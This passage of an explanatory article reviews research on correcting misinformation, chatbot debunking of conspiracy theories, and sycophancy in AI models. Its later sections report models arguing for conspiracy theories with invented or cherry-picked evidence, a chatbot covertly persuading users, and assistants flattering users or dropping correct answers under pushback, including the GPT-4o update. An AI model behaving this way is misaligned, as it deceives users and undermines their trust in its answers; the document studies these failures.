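The correction did weaken over the following week, however. The difference in belief between people who had seen it and people who had seen only the claim shrank by a little over a third. Belief in the corrected group doubled, but part of that rise was not due to the correction fading, since belief also rose among people who had seen only the claim.

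In the four-country experiments by Porter and Wood, most effects of the corrections were still measurable after more than two weeks. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* describes a follow-up with 1,110 people one week after they had seen corrective graphics. Several versions of the graphics still reduced a misperception about body temperature and the virus. One version left belief in a second misperception, about prevention, 11% lower than in the control group, but the overall comparison of the groups was not significant.

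### Three weeks at the Olympics

The study of the 2024 Paris Olympics followed people for about three weeks. Before the opening ceremony, Wack and colleagues showed participants three true and three false posts. Participants rated each post from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate) and then read a fact-check of it. After the Games, they rated the same posts again, mixed with six new ones. The main analysis covered 606 people, with 228 in South Africa, 191 in France and 187 in the United States.

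False posts that people had seen fact-checked scored 3.86, and new false posts scored 3.79, with higher scores meaning "inaccurate". This tiny difference is the opposite of what backfire would produce. Because each person rated both kinds of post, *d* here is the average difference between a person's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences: 0.068 divided by about 1.4, or 0.048. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 52% of people were more doubtful of the fact-checked posts and 48% were more doubtful of the new ones.

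In the same experiment, three weeks after learning that a post was false, people doubted it barely more than a false post they had never seen. Familiarity may have cancelled some of the correction's benefit, but the experiment can't show how much, because everyone who saw a post in the first round also saw its fact-check. Two corrections did last, one about a supposed COVID-19 vaccine requirement (*d* = 0.39) and one about a ban on an energy drink (*d* = 0.17).

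Confirming true posts had a much more lasting effect. After the Games, people rated true posts they had seen confirmed at 2.20 on average, compared with 3.40 for new true posts. This may be because familiarity and the fact-check both make a true post more believable, whereas they have opposite effects on belief in a false post.

Participants also guessed how many of 100 fellow citizens would call each post accurate. They guessed about 56 for false posts they had seen fact-checked and 54 for new ones (*d* = 0.125). If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 55% of people guessed higher for the fact-checked posts. Wack and colleagues call this an illusory consensus effect. A fact-check may suggest that a rumour is popular, since there is little point in denying something nobody believes. The effect was statistically significant among Americans (*d* = 0.219) but not in France or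 South Africa. A rise of two people in 100 is a small drawback if the correction works.

### Who sees the corrections

Many people who believe a false claim never come across a correction. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey with the web histories of 2,525 Americans in the weeks around the vote. They estimated that 44% of adults visited an untrustworthy news site, and fewer than half of those also visited a fact-checking site. Of the 111 people who read a dubious article that fact-checkers had specifically rebutted, only three (3%) also read the rebuttal. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Some of the others may have heard a correction on television or from a friend, which web histories don't record.

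The myth that fraud decided the 2020 election followed a similar course. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that a shortened Associated Press fact-check, shown to people in January 2021, lowered belief in false fraud claims by 0.20 points on a four-point scale. It also lowered belief among people who approved of Trump. But web histories from the election period showed that only 4% of Trump's supporters and 9% of Joe Biden's had opened a fact-check about fraud.

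Most of them weren't reading mainly false news either. More than 80% of page views of articles about fraud went to those that questioned the claims, and even Trump's supporters saw more of these than of articles that didn't. The larger problem was that people read so little about the subject. More than half of Trump's supporters opened no article about fraud, although the data leave out posts they read on social media.

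After seeing an article sceptical of the fraud claims, Trump's supporters saw one that left the claims unchallenged within a week 34% of the time, compared with 17% for Biden's supporters. Lavigne and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which science news made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate, but an opinion piece sceptical of climate change then wiped out the gain. Hearing the other side again may therefore sometimes explain what looks like forgetting.

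### When politicians repeat the claim

Someone who reads one article about the birth certificate may hear politicians and commentators question Obama's birthplace for years afterwards. Nyhan thinks such messages are especially powerful when they come from a person's own party. Trump had been one of the myth's loudest promoters until September 2016, when he said that "President Obama was born in the United States, period." A HuffPost/YouGov poll found that Republicans were then less likely than in January to say Obama was born abroad, though a substantial majority still wouldn't say he was born in America.

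Nyhan therefore wants fact-checkers to put pressure on politicians as well as inform the public. He cites a field experiment in which researchers reminded American state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than their colleagues to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned.

Party leaders can't be the whole explanation, though, because some false beliefs seem to last without a party's support. Nyhan notes that most Americans question the safety of genetically modified food, despite a scientific consensus that it is safe to eat, and that Democrats and Republicans don't consistently differ on the issue.

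### Accepting the fact and keeping the candidate

People who accept a correction may still support the politician who misled them. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested this in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, using Trump's convention speech and FBI crime statistics. They surveyed 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 on Mechanical Turk. Participants rated the change in crime out of 5, with higher numbers meaning a bigger increase. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump's supporters gave an average rating of 4.17 without the FBI statistics and 3.31 with them. A statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejecting the statistics weakened the correction but didn't undo it, as the average among supporters who also read it was 3.62.

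On a five-point scale, Trump's supporters rated him only 0.10 points lower after the fact-check in one sample and 0.21 points lower in the other. Neither drop was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a small real one. His supporters also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate (2.7 out of 4, down from 3.0), even as their beliefs moved towards those statistics.

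In a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, Nyhan and colleagues corrected Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio by pointing out that unemployment had fallen in both states. His supporters' beliefs moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, those who had seen the correction were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him.

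Voters can rationally keep supporting a politician after accepting that one of his claims is false, since they can have many reasons to support him. But their continued support may help false beliefs last, because they will probably keep listening to him and so will hear the claim again.

### What changes when an assistant does the correcting

An AI assistant can respond to a false claim as soon as someone makes it, which removes much of the problem of getting corrections to the people who need them. The quiz-maker may never look for an article about Obama's birth certificate, but she will read the reply that contains her ten questions. The timing may help too. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) labelled headlines true or false before, during or after people read them. A week later, people who had seen the labels after the headlines were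 best at telling true from false. An assistant's correction also comes after the claim. But it still reaches only people who use an assistant and happen to mention what they believe.

Even a well-timed correction fades. The quiz-maker's brother-in-law may bring up Kenya every Christmas, and the effect of one sentence from an assistant may not last through many of those conversations, although that of a longer exchange with a chatbot might last longer. The assistant can correct her again whenever the claim comes up, but Nyhan's review suggests that the effects of repeated corrections often don't accumulate. This hardly matters for the quiz itself, because if the quiz is on Saturday, the correction only has to last until then to keep Kenya off the answer sheet.

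## What happens when a chatbot does the correcting?

Most of the earlier experiments gave every participant the same short correction. A chatbot can write a correction for each person and then answer that person's objections. Researchers first tested this on a large scale with conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had considered these beliefs almost immune to evidence because they thought believers needed them for a sense of certainty or control.

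### Three rounds with a believer

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out anyone who rated it below 50.

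About 60% of the believers then discussed their theory with the model. It had their explanation and rating, and instructions to persuade them they were wrong. The control group chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Afterwards, everyone rated the sentence again.

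Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, the debunking group's belief fell by about 20%, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. Selecting people with high ratings can cause regression to the mean, but the small falls in the control groups show that this explains little of the effect. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the people who debated the model therefore still leaned towards their theory, though many were less sure of it.

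The conversations worked less well on people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 11 points. Among people who had chosen fraud in the 2020 election as their theory, belief fell by 10.6 points.

The effect also lasted. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in their theory again after 10 days and after two months, and the average rating had not measurably risen. Even if the 14% who didn't come back had all returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The fact-checks of posts about the Paris Olympics, by contrast, had lost nearly all their effect after three weeks.

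*Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original article. Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

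### Is it the facts or the conversation?

The model was patient, polite and well informed, and any of these qualities might have produced the effect. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that this work identified relevant facts and evidence as the key element. Whether people think the facts come from a machine doesn't seem to matter much. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human.

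If facts are what persuade people, a list of them might work as well as a conversation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the other within days of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second suspected a conspiracy. Some debated it with a model, some read a list of the known facts, and some chatted about something else.

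In both experiments, the debate lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat. It beat the list by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list itself had very little effect. The debate may have worked better because it could address the particular detail that made someone suspicious, or because people pay attention to a reply addressed to them but skim a list. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

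The effect was about half as large as in the 2024 experiments, perhaps because there was less evidence to cite. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. Republicans believed the conspiracy theories more strongly, but the effect of the debates did not differ reliably between the parties.

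Evidence of longer-term benefits was mixed. Two months after debating the first attempt on Trump's life, participants were less likely than the comparison groups to think that most people would never learn the truth about a second attempt. But in a planned follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the debates had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

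A chatbot can also ask questions without supplying any facts. Meyer, Enders and colleagues instructed one to ask people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what doubts they had about it. Belief fell, but the drop did not differ significantly from that among people who reflected on their theory without a chatbot. Belief also fell by a similar amount when people reflected on ordinary ideas, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism. A method that weakens ordinary beliefs as much as conspiracy theories does not favor true beliefs over false ones. Some of the decline may not have been due to reflection, since all participants started with fairly high ratings, between 6 and 9 out of 10.

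The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere did not change their minds, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that reflection might even strengthen this group's beliefs. The 2024 experiments gave people evidence, and belief still fell by about 9 points among the most conspiracy-minded tenth. If reflection backfires on this group, the cause may be the lack of new information rather than the challenge to their beliefs.

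### Election fraud and antisemitism

People in the 2024 experiments chose their own theories, and many of those had little to do with party politics. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested a harder case. Before the 2024 presidential election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot gave people evidence against the specific claim they had made. Another, instructed not to use evidence or reasoning, told people that their claim was false. In the second experiment, a third group argued about cats and dogs.

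Evidence left people less certain of their claim than a bare denial did, by 4.1 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 4.6 in the second. The bare denial had no measurable effect on certainty compared with talking about pets. Evidence also lowered people's ratings of how likely it was that fraud had changed the election result, by 3.6 points more than the chat about pets did, but the results of the second experiment don't establish that it worked better than a bare denial on this question. None of the conversations measurably changed whether people expected a fair count in 2024.

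Hopkins and colleagues report that belief fell most among the strongest deniers, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. In their supplementary analysis, high ratings tended to fall and low ratings tended to rise, and the benefit of the evidence mostly didn't depend on people's initial ratings. The one statistically significant exception was a weaker effect among stronger deniers. The results therefore don't show that strong deniers are easier to persuade, though they also give no sign of worldview backfire among them.

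In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested beliefs tied to prejudice. Their 1,224 American participants each endorsed at least one antisemitic theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group debated the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Another chatted with the model about working from home, and a third group read a notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

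The debate lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the notice. The notice made the researchers' opinion of the belief obvious, so its much smaller effect helps answer the objection that participants simply tell researchers what they want to hear.

Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which holds that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one person each. A standard rebuttal would not address many of these claims, but a chatbot can respond to whichever ones a participant raises. The debates were somewhat less effective among the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly.

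The table shows how much further belief fell after a debate than in each comparison group, in points out of 100. For the election experiments, the measure is certainty about the person's own claim.

| Experiment | Unrelated chat | Denial or label without evidence | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice of theory, first experiment | 16.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Own choice of theory, second experiment | 12.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
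| Election fraud, first experiment | Not tested | 4.1 | Not tested |
| Election fraud, second experiment | 4.4 | 4.6 | Not tested |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 9.3 | Not tested |
| Attempt on Trump's life | 7.0 | Not tested | 5.6 |
| Kirk assassination | 7.5 | Not tested | 6.5 |

The effects were smallest for election fraud, but the subject alone may not explain this, because people who had chosen election fraud in the 2024 experiments showed a 10.6-point fall.

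In the antisemitism experiment, Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the debate's original effect remained about a month later. Average belief in the debate group was 82.3 at the start, 67.4 just after the debate and 70.3 at the follow-up. About four-fifths of that fall lasted, but the estimate is lower because belief in the control group also drifted down during the month. The effect was less durable than the 2024 result, but still substantial for one short conversation.

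### When people hear that the chatbot is biased

Most people in these experiments had little reason to think the chatbot was on the other side politically, but that may change. Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have complained that AI models reproduce human prejudices. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests whether such accusations make a chatbot's corrections less effective.

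One study surveyed 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, each of whom held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Because some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown, participants first chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. They then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence. Anyone who switched to the economists' view after the conversation scored 0 for the misconception.

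Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One gave no information. Another said that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, but didn't say in which direction. A third warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the participant's opposing party, so Republicans read about left-wing sources and Democrats about right-wing ones.

The last screen added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of the two men together. All the facts and photographs were real.

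Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 points after the warning about training data and 0.86 points after the version with Altman. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning made almost no difference. The partisan warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, and on strong and weak partisans.

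The transcripts show that people wrote more and argued more after the strongest warning, but weren't measurably more dismissive. Such arguing is supposed to cause worldview backfire, and DiGiuseppe and Robison could observe it directly, which Nyhan and Reifler could not. The group that got this warning changed its views less but still moved towards the economists' view, so the warning made people more resistant without causing backfire.

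Distrust of ChatGPT could have caused both the arguing and the resistance, so the arguing may not have caused the resistance. That distrust need not come from partisan loyalty, since it is reasonable to give a slanted source less weight.

The 28% may also be too low. All four groups talked to ChatGPT, and everyone had started with at least moderate agreement, so regression to the mean probably caused some of the fall in each group. If agreement would have dropped by 0.20 points without any conversation, ChatGPT's own effect would be 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 points with one, a reduction of 34%. The experiment also tested more than the correction of facts, because some of the statements were partly about policy, such as the claim that the federal government should cut spending when it faces financial difficulties.

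*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments showing that reading a general warning before talking to a model can help people resist its attempts to change their views. Such warnings may protect people from a misleading chatbot, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that they can also make people less receptive to an accurate one.

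### The same methods can spread falsehoods

A chatbot that can reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory may also be able to increase it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

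The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third used standard GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four models that were then among the most advanced, with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the models' claims that were false when they argued for the theory. It leaves out one of these four models, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories.

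| Model | Belief after arguing against | Belief after arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it, with or without its safeguards. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three newer models mostly followed the instruction, so a capable model won't necessarily refuse to mislead people.

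Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion who would post in support of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by at most 9 points with any model. This may be because people are more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe.

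Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its promotion of conspiracy theories about two-thirds less effective, but did not significantly weaken its debunking. This was partly because the model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because keeping to accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief, though less than it did without that instruction, by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving out the context. Checking each sentence would not catch this deception, since each could be true.

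If a model had misled participants, the researchers told them so afterwards, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction. Most changes were much smaller. Participants were also corrected almost immediately and told that the model had misled them, so a correction might work less well on someone who had believed a falsehood for months.

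These results make an assistant's accuracy critical, because people can seldom check a model's claims during a conversation, and the same kind of detailed argument can persuade them whether it is right or wrong. Developers cannot rely on users to notice when a chatbot is wrong. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and found the chatbot promoting the theories less adversarial than the one debunking them. Across all four experiments, people rated the debunking chatbots slightly higher, but the difference was too small to show which chatbot was telling the truth. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political identity made no reliable difference.

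In the 2024 debunking experiments, a professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline false, people became less likely to believe the headline. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a confident error could still persuade people. If an assistant wrongly told the quiz-maker that Obama was born in Kenya, she might well put that on the answer sheet.

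### Outside the experiment

The debates differ from ordinary use. Participants had agreed to take a paid survey and had to finish the conversation to complete it, while an ordinary user can change the subject or close the window. The model had instructions to change participants' minds and kept to the subject, whereas an assistant usually has some other task to help with.

In the first election experiment, 15% of participants assigned to a chat with evidence dropped out, compared with 7% of those assigned to a chat with a bare denial. If the people who left were the most resistant, the results would exaggerate the effect. When Hopkins and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the effect on certainty fell only from 4.1 points to 3.6. That calculation doesn't cover people who would never start such a conversation. Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge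 and worry that believers might see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

Chatbots do seem less persuasive in everyday use than in survey experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly tried to persuade people over eight weeks and hardly changed their politics. Velez argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force users into a political argument and everyday conversations may offer few openings for one. But a familiar assistant that remembers earlier conversations could be more persuasive than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, because people may trust it more. The experiment also measured political views, which tend to change less than factual beliefs.

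Some people ask for corrections without prompting from researchers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks on the social network X between February and September 2025. Users sent them to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and to Perplexity, an AI search service, and they made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Li and Bakker, in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, studied AI fact-checks attached to X posts as notes. Someone who asks whether a post is true already has some doubt about it or wants to settle an argument. The quiz-maker had not asked for a fact-check, only for ten questions, and mentioned Kenya as if it were common knowledge.

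None of these studies measured what happens to people's beliefs when an assistant corrects a passing remark. The survey experiments suggest that people would move towards the truth if the assistant gave them evidence. But they would probably read a sentence or two rather than debate the point for eight minutes, so the effect would probably be smaller and might not last as long.

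## Why do assistants agree with users who are wrong, and what does it cost?

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the chatbot to disagree. An everyday assistant usually gets no such instruction, and its training may have unintentionally pushed it toward agreeing.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training starts with a model writing two replies to the same message and a judge, either a paid worker or another AI model, picking the better one. Suppose that in one reply the model gives the quiz-maker a question whose answer is "Kenya", and in the other it tells her that Obama was born in Hawaii. Most judges should pick the second, but a judge who is in a hurry or doesn't know the facts may pick whichever is more pleasant to read.

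Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a judge would prefer one to the other:

Chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If agreeing with the user adds 0.2 to one answer's score, its chance rises to 55%. Someone reading through the comparisons would hardly notice such a slight preference.

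Finally, developers train the assistant to write answers that score highly. They also penalise it for straying far from the model they started with, because a model that pursues the score alone can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible balance between score and penalty gives each answer this probability:

New probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

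The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model used to agree with a false remark 20% of the time and correct it the other 80%. Assume also that agreeing scores 0.2 higher than correcting, and that β is 0.1. Agreement then gets a weight of 0.20 × exp(2), or about 1.48, while correction keeps its weight of 0.80. The new chance of agreement is 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.80), or about 65%. In this example, judges who favour agreement 55 times in 100 make the assistant agree more than three times as often as before.

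Training would amplify a preference for accuracy in the same way. Suppose judges can tell that the remark is false and add 0.3 to the score of an accurate answer. Correcting then scores 0.1 more than agreeing, so training makes agreement rarer. The table shows how often the same model would agree after training, for different values of β.

| β | Agreeing scores 0.2 more | Correcting scores 0.1 more |
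|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 3% |

When the judges don't know the facts, they therefore can't reward accuracy, and the small bonus for agreement decides the outcome. These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how a real assistant will behave, because real training rarely reaches the exact balance in the formula and also rewards many other qualities.

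### What the judges preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference like this in data Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and worked out which features predicted people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness helped too. The 5-point advantage in the worked example is therefore realistic.

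They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That preference may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was made difficult on purpose by using the best of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing answer.

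Human judges also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so they couldn't check anything. They also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and someone who does may well like being corrected less than a stranger likes reading the correction.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, closer to the quiz-maker's case, they asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet in passing. All the assistants could identify the real poet when asked, but they often used the wrong poet's name in their analysis without correcting it.

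The evidence that preference training causes sycophancy is mixed. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each message and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the assistant went along with users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's own preference training, it became more likely to repeat a user's wrong attribution and to praise work the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when preference training began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

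Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 13 saved versions of models from five families. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, mostly didn't drop a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. That training begins with imitating example answers, before any judge compares two of them, so the result points more clearly to the process of turning a text predictor into an assistant than to preference training alone. When the objection named a different answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

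### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

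OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked like improvements. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

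Under the formula, harmless-looking changes could add up to this because rewards add inside the exponent, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a model agrees with false remarks 5% of the time and β is 0.1. One change that adds 0.1 to the reward for agreeing raises the rate to about 13%. Three such changes together raise it to 51%, although a team testing each one separately would never see a rate above 13%. OpenAI has not published the real figures.

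OpenAI's checks before release also failed, because none of the tests a model had to pass measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users can tell immediately whether a reply is pleasant, but they may not find out for weeks that it was wrong.

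Tone may also play a part. The student newspaper Cherwell (2026) reports that when Oxford researchers trained models to sound warmer, the models became less reliable. When the researchers used the same training to make models sound colder, accuracy held steady or improved slightly, so the warmth seems to have caused the decline.

### How models hold up under pressure

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook questions about climate science correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model abandoned correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver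 of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026).

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) misreported this as eight out of ten models changing their responses. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and loses 33 of those answers under pressure, it loses about 26 of them, or eight-tenths of the 33, to mild disagreement alone. That loss is serious, but much smaller than the 72 answers the model would lose if eight in ten of all its correct answers changed.

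Some of these failures may have happened because the models couldn't tell that fabricated evidence was worthless. When the researchers showed models a scientific claim with some evidence and asked whether the evidence supported it, the best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. But this can't explain most of the changes, which came before the researchers had offered any evidence.

The researchers also challenged only correct answers, so every change counted as a failure. In ordinary use, the person objecting is sometimes right. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested models on both correct and incorrect answers and found that they gave up the correct ones less often, so some of their willingness to change their answers is useful. But rebuttals that included more reasoning were more persuasive, even when the reasoning was wrong.

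A second study found much lower rates. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and sent each one to each of seven models 50 times in a row within a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the share of replies affirming the falsehood ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or four replies in 5,000, to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. The share was 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and below 1.5% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 70B.

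These percentages can't be compared with the UNESCO figures. Many of the Arizona statements were absurd, and repeating a statement adds no argument for it. The denominators also differ. A model that rejects a claim 49 times and accepts it on the fiftieth has affirmed it in only 2% of its replies, yet the user ends up with the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the last, an increase that the average over all 50 prompts doesn't show.

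Rodriguez and colleagues also tried 33 increasingly forceful prompts, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies to them, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), although many of those replies were sarcastic and hard to classify. When the researchers showed models their own false replies in a new conversation, four of the seven corrected every one. Like the assistants that misattributed poems, these models could recognise the error but didn't do so reliably in the original conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false replies, but four is too few to mean much.

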